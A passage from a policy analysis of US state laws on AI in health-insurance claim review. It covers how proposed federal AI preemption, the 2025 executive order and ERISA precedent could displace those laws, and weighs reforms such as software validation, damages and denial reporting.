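(Silverboard and colleagues give the Georgia bill as SB 544.) Five of the nine laws were in force by December 2026.

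Most of these laws bar insurers only from using software as the "sole" basis for a denial, a standard that an insurer can meet easily, perhaps with just a clinician's quick signature. Utah's requirement of independent judgment is better in principle, but a regulator could not easily check compliance.

Maryland's reporting rule may be more useful than any of the sign-off rules. Medicare could not see the rise in UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denials from the company's overall figures, but Maryland's commissioner will see denials by service and can investigate a sharp increase. The commissioner will also know which denials involved software, as long as insurers interpret the question honestly. Washington's report also depends on honest interpretation, since each insurer decides whether AI "aided" a denial that came after a program declined to approve the request.

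### Who can enforce them

State regulators enforce these laws. In California, the director of the Department of Managed Health Care can penalize health plans for each violation and must check their compliance during periodic visits. A willful violation by one of these plans is also a crime. The state's insurance commissioner can penalize the other insurers that the act covers. Insurance commissioners also enforce the laws in Texas, Washington and Maryland. Alabama's insurers send their certificates to the state's Department of Insurance.

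Neither the California section on health plans nor the Texas act gives patients a right to sue, and the 2026 laws on insurers do not appear to either. Silverboard and colleagues describe only one health-related AI law of 2026 as letting injured people sue, Oregon's law on companion chatbots.

A violation could still serve as evidence, in a bad-faith claim over an individual policy or an ERISA suit over a fully insured plan.

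### Which plans they reach

ERISA's saving clause preserves state laws on AI in coverage decisions for fully insured employer plans, but its deemer clause prevents them from applying to self-insured plans. The Illinois downcoding law expressly exempts self-insured plans.

Lawyers for employers may argue for broader preemption. *The ERISA Edit*, a newsletter from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, says there is a strong argument that ERISA preempts SB 1120 as applied to employer plans. In 1978 the Ninth Circuit held that ERISA preempts direct regulation of employer plans under the California act that SB 1120 amends. The Labor Department had taken the same position in 1976 and repeated it in 1996, adding that California could reach fully insured plans only indirectly, by regulating their insurers. In a 2024 case about state-law suits against Cigna, the Ninth Circuit called the advance authorization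 of care a "central matter of plan administration."

The preemption argument is convincing for self-insured plans. It probably fails for insured plans, because SB 1120 regulates them indirectly through the insurer, the route the Labor Department described, and *Rush Prudential* upheld a comparable Illinois law on outside review. The 2024 decision is a closer precedent for a lawsuit by a patient or hospital than for a regulator's rule. No court appears to have ruled on whether federal law preempts any of the AI laws.

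Medicare Advantage plans follow federal rules instead. SB 1120 applies to California's Medicaid plans only if the state gets any federal approvals it needs and does not put federal funding at risk. If the woman with the broken hip lived in California and had bought her policy herself, a clinician would have had to consider her own records before refusing the eleven days. In her employer's self-insured plan, she would have only the federal right to a full and fair review.

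### General rules that also cover software

In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI, which a state's insurance department can issue to the companies it regulates. KFF reports that at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by early April 2026. The bulletin covers all kinds of insurance and every stage from pricing to paying claims. Regulators who issue it expect insurers to keep written policies on AI, control the risk of bad outcomes, and answer questions about how they and their vendors built, tested and used a system.

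The bulletin explains how existing insurance law applies when software makes or supports a decision, and it adds no new prohibitions. A commissioner can therefore ask for accuracy tests of tools like nH Predict, but the bulletin does not require insurers to have run any. It is also harder to preempt than a statute like SB 1120, because the underlying rules on fair claims practices are not specific to AI.

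Consumer protection law is another general source of authority. All fifty states prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. Attorneys general enforce these laws, and some states let consumers sue as well. Colorado and Utah have added provisions on AI to their consumer protection laws. In 2024 the Massachusetts attorney general instead published an advisory on how existing laws apply to companies that develop, sell or use AI.

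### The ten-year ban and the executive order

In 2025, congressional Republicans tried and failed to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into that year's budget law. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), the ban would have displaced all state AI laws that were not generally applicable and replaced them with "essentially nothing." It would clearly have displaced California's rules on software in utilization review. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose another ban.

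President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. An executive order cannot displace state law without authority from Congress or the Constitution, and this one does not try to. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it instructs officials to put pressure on states in several other ways:

- The Attorney General must set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court.
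- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on it lose part of their remaining federal broadband money as far as the law allows.
- Agencies must consider giving discretionary grants only to states that have no conflicting AI law or that promise not to enforce it while they receive the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state ones.
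- White House advisers must draft a bill to preempt conflicting state laws.

The grant conditions could matter most for claim review. A state that needed the money might agree to stop enforcing its statute, and no court would have to decide whether the statute was valid.

The order exempts three subjects from the proposed bill: child safety, data center infrastructure, and a state's own purchase and use of AI. It also allows for "other topics as shall be determined," but does not list insurance or health care.

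The Attorney General announced the task force in a January 9, 2026 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026). The Commerce Department's list was due by March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The executive order singles out only one state law, a Colorado act against "algorithmic discrimination."

The AI company xAI sued Colorado over that act on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit later that month. The department argued that the act violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes. This appears to be the first time the federal government has tried to invalidate a state AI law since the order (Proskauer, *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking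 to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*). Colorado's attorney general reportedly agreed to suspend enforcement (FindKnowDo, *DOJ Seeks to Block Colorado AI Anti-Discrimination Law*), and the legislature has since replaced the act with a less demanding one.

Claim-review statutes would be harder to attack in this way. California bars software that discriminates "directly or indirectly," but only "in violation of state or federal law," so the clause adds little to insurers' existing obligations. A rule that a clinician must sign a denial raises no equal protection question. The order also suggests arguing that state laws interfere with interstate commerce, but that argument is weak here because Congress left insurance regulation to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act. Disclosure rules are more vulnerable to challenge. The order directs the Commerce Department to identify laws that compel companies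 using AI to disclose information in a way that would violate the First Amendment, and an insurer might make that claim against Utah's or Washington's reporting duty. But insurers already report a great deal to their regulators, so the insurer would have to explain why this report is different.

### The White House framework and a rival Senate bill

On March 20, 2026, the administration published its legislative framework, in which it asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws but spare general laws that protect the public. It also proposed that states not penalize AI developers when others use their models unlawfully. The framework contains few details and does not mention insurance claims.

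Whether a law like SB 1120 would survive depends on how Congress wrote the framework into law. A state would describe SB 1120 as an exercise of traditional state power because it protects consumers. But the framework's exception is for general laws, and some of SB 1120's provisions apply only to software, so it seems more natural to read them as falling outside the exception. The framework's clause on developers might also protect a company that sells a denial algorithm to insurers, if a court decided that the insurer was the one breaking the law.

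Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed a more modest bill, which the law firm Reed Smith contrasts with the administration's approach. The bill would set a federal floor, displacing state AI laws only where they conflict with its provisions and allowing states to add stronger protections. The administration wants something closer to a ceiling. The difference is large for claim review, because there are almost no federal provisions for a state law to conflict with.

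### The House draft of June 2026

The most detailed federal text is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released on June 4, 2026. Four other members supported it, but a House Democratic commission on AI opposed it hours later, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft mainly concerns catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Section 121 would suspend some state laws for three years in return for federal audits and transparency rules.

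The operative clause, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), forbids states to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Development means what a developer does before deployment, such as training a model or deciding whether it is good enough to release. Deployment means making the model available for use. The draft then preserves three kinds of state law:

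- laws "of general applicability";
- "any remedy existing under the common law of any State";
- laws on what happens "upon or after the deployment" of a model, including its use.

The third clause protects most of SB 1120, which governs how insurers use software. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), another law firm's analysis, lists health care, consumer protection and common-law claims among the areas the draft would not preempt. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also lists consumer protection, and adds product liability.

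An insurer can also be a developer. Under the draft, anyone who fine-tunes an existing model (adjusts it by further training) is the developer of the result, so an insurer that trained a purchased model on its old claims would qualify. Suppose a state required insurers to check a program's predictions about nursing stays against what later happened to patients. The draft would probably preempt a requirement to pass this test before first using the program, because the state would be regulating the decision to deploy it. The clause on use would protect a requirement to run the test every year while using the program.

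California requires the second kind of test, but it also requires insurers to revise the software. Revising a machine-learning model can mean retraining it, so it is unclear whether the law regulates use or development. Bullock thinks courts would look at what a law does rather than how the legislature labeled it. The precedent is a California ban on selling meat from mistreated pigs, which the Supreme Court struck down because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, and only the federal government could issue such orders. Under this approach, a state rule that companies could satisfy only by changing how they train a model would probably be preempted.

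Most claim-review rules pass that test. An insurer can comply with the rule on individual circumstances by giving its reviewers the patient's records and time to read them, without retraining a model. It can comply with the revision rule by changing how staff use the program's output or by no longer using the program. But Bullock believes the draft would almost certainly displace Colorado's replacement AI law and some California privacy rules on automated decisions, which many people would have considered laws about use. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so judges would have no direct precedent for interpreting it.

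In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen condemned the draft on the day of its release, objecting that it would leave oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. That is a fair complaint about AI development, but the title overstates the draft's effect on consumer law, which the draft expressly preserves.

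### The Senate draft and the bills of late 2026

In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe releases. The bill would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays reporting by Reuters. The senators had not published the text. If the override covers the same ground as the bill, it would affect only state laws on catastrophic risk, but if it covers state AI laws in general, it could override every statute in the tables above.

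By early December, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on the most advanced AI models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None of them would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Trahan, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, also co-wrote the June draft, which took the opposite approach with its three-year suspension.

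### What each proposal would displace

The next table applies each text to four kinds of state law that might help someone with an individual policy: statutes on software in claim review, such as SB 1120; general insurance rules, such as California's limit of five business days for ordinary decisions; laws against deceptive practices; and laws allowing bad-faith suits over wrongful denials.

| Proposal and status | Claim-review statute | General insurance rule | Consumer protection law | Bad-faith suit |
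|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban (failed in 2025) | Displaced | Kept | Kept, except provisions written for AI | Kept |
| Executive order (in force) | Not displaced, but open to lawsuits and grant conditions | Unaffected | Provisions written for AI open to the same pressure | Unaffected |
| White House framework (recommendation) | Ambiguous; probably displaced if Congress finds it "cumbersome" | Kept | Kept | Kept against insurers; ambiguous against software developers |
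| Blackburn bill (proposed) | Kept unless it conflicts with the bill | Kept | Kept unless it conflicts | Probably kept |
| House draft (not law) | Mostly kept; ambiguous for rules that affect training, testing or revision | Kept | Kept; ambiguous for provisions written for AI | Kept expressly |
| Senate draft (no text in September) | Unknown | Unknown, probably kept | Unknown | Unknown |
| Three bills of late 2026 (not law) | Kept | Kept | Kept | Probably kept |

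Only the executive order has any legal force, and it binds federal officials rather than states.

Congress could preempt the software provisions of a state's claim-review statute and leave the rest in force. In California, that would preserve an older rule that no individual except a competent clinician may deny care on medical grounds. Insurers would still need clinicians for those denials, unless an insurer persuaded a court that the rule does not cover software because software is not an "individual." Patients would lose the rules on group data, accuracy and disclosure of the software. The state's power to inspect the software would be in doubt, because California's general inspection law would remain but the sentence applying it to algorithms would not.

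State insurance laws may also be protected by the McCarran-Ferguson Act, under which a federal statute does not override a state law regulating insurance unless the federal statute "specifically relates to the business of insurance." None of the AI proposals with a published text appears to mention insurance, so a state could argue that even a broad AI law leaves its claim-review statute in force. The federal government would reply that a later Congress can override an earlier one, and that a clause displacing "any" state law on AI plainly covers laws on insurers' use of AI. Courts would also have to decide whether utilization review is part of the "business of insurance." Congress could avoid the dispute by stating in the AI law whether it preempts state insurance laws.

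### One national standard

State AI laws burden insurers that operate in many states. RISE, advising health plans, describes a "growing patchwork" of requirements, each with its own disclosure formats, audits and reporting dates. The rules on AI itself also differ. Georgia expressly lets AI participate in decisions if a provider approves the denials. Texas forbids using an automated system to make a denial, even in part, and its definition includes systems that only make recommendations. An insurer that wants one review process for both states has to design it for Texas and give up some of the savings in Georgia. Separate certificates, quarterly reports and annual reports add costs that customers eventually pay, and they burden small insurers and new software companies most. The executive order also cites the burden on start-ups.

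Supporters of the House draft make an industry-wide case for it. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin warned that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would slow American companies while doing little for consumers. Obernolte and Trahan argued that a person's protection should not depend on their zip code.

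The patchwork of state laws is smaller for health insurance than the term suggests, because it does not cover self-insured employer plans or Medicare Advantage, where insurers already follow a single set of federal rules. RISE itself finds the same four principles across the 2026 laws: a clinician's final say, consideration of individual circumstances, disclosure and continuing checks. It advises plans to build their programs around them. Insurers have also long adapted to different deadlines, mandated benefits and appeal rules as a condition of selling insurance in each state.

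The states' main argument against preemption is that no federal standard is available to replace theirs. The House draft's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue and concern catastrophic risks, not coverage for nursing stays. Medicare officials declined to add rules on AI for 2026, and RISE thinks states treated that as an opening. The Department of Health and Human Services has proposed dropping a requirement for "model cards," which document AI tools, from its certification of health record software. California's attorney general objected, according to Reed Smith. SB 1120 requires insurers to follow any federal health department rules on AI as well as its own. The subject is also not especially partisan, since the Texas act passed the state's Senate 30 to 0 and its House 116 to 13.

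The insurers' argument would be much stronger if they or the administration proposed a federal claim-review standard as detailed as California's. They would still have to persuade Congress to make it a ceiling, because a floor like Blackburn's would let Texas keep its stricter rule, and the insurer with customers in Atlanta and Dallas would have the same problem.

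## Whether the ERISA record predicts what AI preemption would do

Employer health plans have operated without most state remedies since *Pilot Life* in 1987, which makes them the obvious precedent for a federal law displacing state rules on AI. The argument from that precedent has four premises:

1. Preemption takes away a rule or remedy that state law had provided.
2. Congress and federal agencies do not replace it.
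3. Insurers wrongly refuse more care because mistakes now cost them less.
4. Software lets them do this on many more claims than human reviewers could handle.

ERISA's history gives some support to each premise, but AI preemption would differ from ERISA in ways that weaken several of them.

### What an AI law would take away

ERISA barred nearly everyone in a private employer's plan from recovering damages, and it exempted self-insured plans from state rules and inspections. Most AI preemption proposals in Congress would leave patients' remedies largely unchanged. Someone with an individual policy might lose the protection of her state's rule on claim-review software while keeping her right to sue her insurer for bad faith.

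Insurance regulators also think state rules on insurers' use of AI might survive. Birrane (2025), in *What Trump Order Limiting State AI Regs Means For Insurers*, argues that under the McCarran-Ferguson Act only a federal statute that specifically regulates insurance can preempt those rules. Birrane is a former Maryland insurance commissioner and the main author of the regulators' model bulletin on AI. NAIC (2025) made the same point to congressional leaders about a general moratorium on state AI regulation. If they are right, the analogy with ERISA fails, because a general federal AI law would not preempt these rules.

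The legal argument is good, but Congress could defeat it with one sentence about insurance. BenefitsPRO (2026) reported that the White House framework of March 2026 recommended no exemption for state insurance or health care laws. The NAIC also warned that insurers and regulators would not know whether state rules still applied until courts settled the question.

ERISA exempts state insurance law from preemption, but courts still threw out bad-faith claims against insurers because they read ERISA's list of remedies as exclusive. Most AI proposals give patients no remedy, so courts would have no list to treat as exclusive, and the House draft expressly keeps common-law remedies. Bad-faith suits should therefore be more likely to survive under AI preemption than they were under ERISA.

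States would have to draft their laws differently, though. ERISA preempted Mississippi's bad-faith rule in *Pilot Life* partly because the rule came from general contract law rather than insurance regulation, whereas most AI preemption proposals would spare a law because it was general. A state could try to satisfy both tests by requiring a clinician to read the patient's record before any medical denial, without mentioning software. Even that might fail if legislators had plainly passed it to stop systems like PxDx. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found little case law on what "generally applicable" would mean for AI and expects courts to disagree. The phrase is not much clearer than ERISA's "relate to," which judges spent decades interpreting.

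### Whether a federal rule would replace the state ones

After *Pilot Life*, Congress took 23 years to give people in self-insured plans external review, and it has still not given them a right to damages. This is only one case, and AI gets far more attention in Washington than benefit claims ever did. Members of the new Congress want to regulate AI, although *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that any bill could be vetoed by an administration that prefers light regulation.

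Federal rules could also be better than the state rules they replace. Bullock thinks the House draft's audits of advanced AI models could work better than the Illinois version, because the Commerce Department can write detailed regulations and Illinois lacks the capacity to run a technical program for out-of-state companies. He would accept preemption that replaced each state protection with an equivalent federal one.

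Nobody has offered that trade for claim review. The House draft's audits concern catastrophic risks. According to BenefitsPRO, federal officials did not suggest that the Labor Department or the Department of Health and Human Services speed up rules on AI in health insurance. Even in medicine itself, federal agencies review only a fraction of the AI that affects patients' care, according to *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence* (Shachar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2026). Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told KFF Health News that the real question is whether regulation should be "state or not at all." He is close to right about claim-review software in the plans that states can regulate.

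Even when Congress provides a replacement, it can arrive late. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have preempted some state laws immediately, while the private auditors who were to oversee AI companies would take years to organize. The revised bill does not override stronger state laws. The gap before a federal replacement takes effect can last for years; the 2010 disclosure requirement for self-insured plans still has not been implemented.

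The House draft has one safeguard that ERISA lacks. Its suspension of state laws would end after three years, so the states would get their power back if Congress did nothing, whereas under ERISA, inaction has favored insurers. The Center for American Progress (2025) draws a similar distinction between a moratorium, which pauses state authority, and preemption, which replaces state law with federal law. It presents the Clean Air Act as a better model because states may exceed the federal minimum.

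### How much insurers would respond

There is good evidence that car insurers respond to legal risk, suggestive evidence that disability insurers do, and thin evidence that health insurers do. Most of this evidence concerns damages, which AI preemption would probably not change. State AI rules affect insurers mainly by making each denial more expensive to issue.

In the earlier example, software that cost $1 a claim paid for itself under ERISA on claims above about $11. Suppose a state now requires a clinician to study the record before every denial, at $60 each, and the software proposes to deny one claim in ten. Review then costs an average of $7 a claim, and the threshold rises to about $76, leaving aside any denials the clinician prevents. If Congress preempted the rule, the insurer could again profitably review claims between $11 and $76, and it could deny larger claims with less care.

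The rule has this effect only if the clinician spends substantial time on each file. A doctor who signs a denial in 1.2 seconds costs the insurer a few cents, so the threshold stays near $11 with or without the rule. Preempting a weak sign-off requirement would therefore change little, which is a better argument for preemption than its defenders usually make.

Losing inspections could matter more. Inspection improved Unum's handling of group claims while ERISA still protected the company from damages. A law that ended the Texas commissioner's power to audit reviewers' software would remove a similar check, though commissioners would keep their general powers to examine insurers. They are already piloting a tool for examining insurers' AI, according to NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026). An insurer might challenge that tool under a broad AI law, but would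 have much more trouble stopping a commissioner from examining the denials.

### Whether software multiplies the harm

One nurse who misunderstood what counts as an emergency could not have affected nearly as many people as UMR's diagnosis lists did.

Insurers reply that they use AI mostly to approve care, and the state survey supports that claim. If software approved most valid requests within minutes, wrongful denials could fall even without state rules. A software error is also easier to correct than thousands of separate human errors, because an inspector who finds one bad list can have the insurer reopen every claim it affected.

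Automation changes which kind of oversight is most useful. Many automated denials are too small for anyone to sue over, even where state law allows damages, but inspecting the software can protect every patient whose claims it reviews. Taking away a regulator's access to the software would therefore do more harm today than it would have when nurses reviewed claims one at a time.

### Who would lose protection

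The table assumes that Congress displaces state rules written for AI and spares general law.

| Coverage | People | State protection against a wrongful automated denial now | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-insured employer plan | 110 million | Almost none | Almost nothing directly |
| Medicare Advantage | 35 million | Almost none | Almost nothing |
| Medicaid managed care | 66 million | Contract terms and, in some states, an AI statute | The statute; the contract terms might survive |
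| Fully insured employer plan | 45 million | Rules and inspections, but no damages | AI rules, and perhaps inspection of software |
| Individual policy | 19 million | Rules, inspections and, in many states, damages | AI rules, and perhaps inspection of software |

AI preemption could remove some state protection from the about 130 million people with Medicaid managed care, fully insured or individual coverage. The other 145 million have little state protection to lose. The immediate losses would affect far fewer than 130 million people because most states, unlike California and Texas, have no statute on claim-review software. Residents of those states would lose the chance that their state will pass one.

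Among people who would lose protections under AI preemption, workers in fully insured employer plans would be worst off because they cannot bring bad-faith claims.

### Predictions that could fail

The ERISA record suggests several consequences if Congress were to preempt state AI laws. The last column again assumes that general law survives.

| Prediction | Evidence that would refute it | How likely |
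|---|---|---|
| Patients' suits over software narrow to what plan documents promise | Judges let people with individual policies take bad-faith claims over automated denials to trial | Unlikely, because bad-faith law is general |
| Regulators receive less data on automated denials | A federal agency collects the counts that Maryland and Washington now require | Likely |
| Congress takes longer to set its own standard | A federal rule on claim-review software within five years | Likely, but hard to attribute to preemption |
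| Insurers describe more of their software as AI | They go on saying that their claim systems are not AI | Fairly likely |
| Wrongful denials rise in fully insured and individual plans | Audits find no more errors in states that lost AI laws than in states that never had them | Possible, but probably a small rise |

The prediction about Congress depends on bargaining. AHIP told KFF Health News that insurers need a "consistent, national approach" to AI. While states can still legislate, insurers have a reason to accept a federal claim-review standard in return for preemption. If Congress grants preemption first, they lose that reason. A three-year limit on preemption would preserve some of it, if insurers expected Congress to let the preemption expire. ERISA fits this account, but fears about premiums also help explain why Congress did not add a damages remedy.

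The easiest prediction to check would be that insurers change how they describe their software. Cigna now denies that PxDx uses AI, which helps it avoid laws on AI. If federal law displaced those laws, including ones like the Texas act that also cover software that follows fixed rules, Cigna would have a reason to argue that PxDx is AI. Earlier federal drafts would have made that argument easy, because their definitions, NAIC complained, were broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets.

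Insurers and employers have moved toward federal protection before. Provident set up a task force to bring its policies under ERISA. About 6% of plans were self-insured when Congress passed ERISA, according to Roosevelt Forward, and 71% of covered workers are in self-insured plans now. The first figure counts plans and the second counts workers, so they aren't directly comparable, and employers also had other reasons to self-insure.

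Testing whether preemption increases wrongful denials would require an audit. Researchers could compare one insurer's fully insured plans in Texas with its plans in a state that never had an AI law, before and after preemption, by having independent clinicians review a random sample of denials from each state and period. Published denial rates would not be enough, since they can also rise when an insurer correctly refuses more requests. If the audits found no difference, either the state AI rules had done little or insurers had not responded to losing them, and the analogy with ERISA would be much weaker.

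After the December 2025 executive order, the National Health Law Program warned that states might pull back their rules on insurers' AI for fear of lawsuits. That forecast has been partly tested. Seven states passed new laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026. The Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous state laws by mid-July, four months after the deadline, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dec. 2025 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026). But Colorado replaced its general AI act with a weaker one after xAI and the Justice Department went to court, so the threat of lawsuits has had some effect.

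### Regulating the software as a product

Jennifer Oliva, the law professor who wanted the FDA to review coverage algorithms, has since proposed that states do it. Her presentation on the FDA route, *AI & Health Insurance*, listed a uniform national rule and preemption that would reduce companies' liability among its advantages. Reduced liability would matter more to insurers than to patients. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) reviews her newer plan, which will appear in the Michigan Law Review.

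Oliva's model Algorithm Validation Act would require a company to validate a coverage algorithm before releasing it. A new state office, staffed with specialists such as data scientists and biostatisticians, would then monitor the product. Companies would have to disclose enough for patients to appeal, and the act would include a private right to sue. The duties would fall on the software vendor, not the health plan. For nH Predict, validation could mean comparing the predicted stays with how patients fared after leaving. The act would restore a rule, a power to inspect and a remedy, which is more than any of the other reforms would restore.

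The act would also have to survive ERISA preemption. Monahan thinks courts could treat it like any other product safety law. She writes that states already regulate pharmacies, tax employers and set rules for software that plan administrators use, and that nobody seriously argues ERISA preempts those laws.

ERISA preemption of a state law on denial software seems a closer question under the tests in the American Medical Association's *ERISA Preemption and challenges to health care plans* (2025). A law that covers software sold to every kind of health plan would easily survive the test of whether it refers to ERISA plans. A court would also ask whether the law governs a central matter of plan administration or disrupts uniform national practice. In *Egelhoff v. Egelhoff* (2001), the Supreme Court held that ERISA preempted a Washington law that changed who received a life insurance benefit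 after a divorce. The Court objected to differing state rules that affect a plan's "system for processing claims and paying benefits," and a denial algorithm is part of such a system.

Much may depend on what the state validates. A state that checks whether a program predicts recovery as accurately as its seller claims is testing a product, but one that checks whether the program's denials were medically correct comes close to deciding what the plan owes.

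Another difficulty is that the software vendor may be the same company that administers the plan, since Cigna developed PxDx and UnitedHealth owns naviHealth. The right to sue is the part of such a state law that ERISA is most likely to displace. Oliva's own presentation lists a state law that provides an alternative way to enforce ERISA as a sign of preemption, and *Corcoran* protected an outside review company as well as the plan that hired it. A state could leave out the right to sue and keep the rest, but injured patients would then be no better off.

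Oliva admits that courts might disagree with her about self-insured plans. She argues that the act would still cover state and local government plans, church plans, Medicaid plans, fully insured plans and Medicare Advantage. She is probably too optimistic about Medicare Advantage, where a federal rule on algorithms already exists and would displace a state one. After *Ahmad*, that preemption could also protect a plan's software vendors.

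Broad AI preemption could block part of this oversight plan. The House draft would probably allow monitoring after release but not premarket validation. So people in self-insured plans, who have almost no state protection today, could lose their most likely way of getting it.

Vendors would object that validation discourages innovation. Oliva answers that if validation makes an unsound algorithm too expensive to sell, "that is a regulatory success." That answer does not help the maker of a sound product who has to prove it state by state. Birrane describes this problem with insurers' pricing models, which each state reviews separately by its own standards, so nationwide approval can take a very long time. States could share the work, as they do through an interstate commission that approves some insurance products centrally.

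Public Citizen's *Model State Law Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence* instead applies to anyone who makes or advises on payment decisions. It would therefore cover third-party administrators, but because the law regulates the coverage decision itself, ERISA would very likely preempt it for self-insured plans.

### Protecting state insurance law

NAIC asked Congress to reject any moratorium or, failing that, to explicitly exempt the business of insurance. An exemption would keep state rules and inspectors in place for roughly 64 million people with fully insured or individual coverage, without relying on litigation under McCarran-Ferguson to preserve them. It would not extend those protections to people in self-insured plans.

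ERISA's saving clause preserved state insurance rules but not state remedies, so Congress would need to write an exemption from AI preemption that covered lawsuits as well as regulation. The exemption should also name companies that review claims for insurers, because a court might decide that their work is not the business of insurance.

Insurers object that an exemption would preserve the patchwork they want to end. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, a trade group for nonprofit insurers, told KFF Health News that dealing with overlapping state and federal laws takes time away from getting patients the right care. Birrane recalls that Congress once told the states to create a uniform licensing system for insurance agents by a deadline or lose their authority over licensing, and they created one. A similar compromise on claim-review rules could give insurers a common standard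 while leaving state regulators in charge.

States can also set conditions when they buy coverage. The Federation of American Scientists recommends doing this through Medicaid managed care contracts, arguing that plans and vendors often build products to the strictest standard that applies to them. This would restore a rule and some inspection for Medicaid members. People with other coverage might also benefit from the same software, but a company can run it with different criteria for each market.

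### A federal right to damages

Only Congress can restore the right to sue for damages that ERISA took away from members of private employers' plans. That right would apply equally to denials by nurses and by software, so nobody would have to argue about what counts as AI.

Opponents of damages would repeat the arguments of the 1990s, when estimates of the effect on premiums ran from almost nothing to 8.6%. Congress could limit the cost by capping damages and allowing suits only against the company that made the decision, not the employer. A cap would weaken the deterrent, which the earlier calculations suggest is already modest for expensive care. Compensating injured patients is a stronger reason to allow damages than deterrence, as in the case of the woman who broke her other hip after her administrator cut short her nursing stay.

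Congress would also have to say that the federal right adds to state law. Otherwise courts might read it as exclusive, as they read ERISA's remedies, and dismiss the bad-faith claims that people with individual policies can bring now.

A smaller reform would guarantee attorney's fees to patients who win, instead of leaving the decision to the judge. In Roosevelt Forward's survey, people earning $50,000 or less were 11 percentage points less likely than people earning more to sue if they were unsure of recovering their fees. Guaranteed fees would cost insurers much less than damages and might make small cases worth a lawyer's time. They would not help a patient who went without the care, since she would usually have no benefit left to win.

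### Reporting denials and reversals

Mandatory reporting would restore part of the power to inspect, and it would require the least new law. In a presentation, Oliva blames federal regulators for the lack of data and notes that ERISA and the Affordable Care Act give them authority to collect it. The Labor Department could begin with self-insured plans. To be useful, the reports would have to separate types of service, because overall rates can hide a change like the one in UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denials. They would also have to record whether software flagged the claim, and how many denials members appealed and the plan reversed.

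*Gobeille* bars states from simply demanding this data from self-insured plans, but the American Medical Association's brief describes a narrow exception. Michigan imposed a 1% tax on paid health claims and required quarterly returns, including from self-insured plans. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit upheld the law because its main purpose was to collect taxes, not data. In 2025 a federal judge in Illinois applied the same reasoning to an Arkansas rule that required plans to report what they paid pharmacies so the state could check whether the payments were fair. A state that wanted denial counts would need a genuine tax or payment rule that depended on them. A tax on paid claims would not work, because its returns would omit denied claims.

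Insurers argue that denial rates mislead, and the comparison of UnitedHealth, Humana and Elevance supports them. Regulators could instead publish denials per member and have clinicians re-examine a random sample of denials, which would avoid relying on reversal rates. Insurers also object to the cost, an argument Medicare officials accepted when they decided not to collect information on software. But administrators already have the records, and many report similar figures for their Marketplace or Medicare plans.

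Somebody has to act on reports, because they do not overturn denials themselves. Massachusetts used its data to end prior authorization for services that insurers almost always approved. The Labor Department has few investigators, but reports would help them choose which administrators to examine. UMR denied all claims for urine drug tests for three years, and a report by type of service would have shown the 100% denial rate in the first year.
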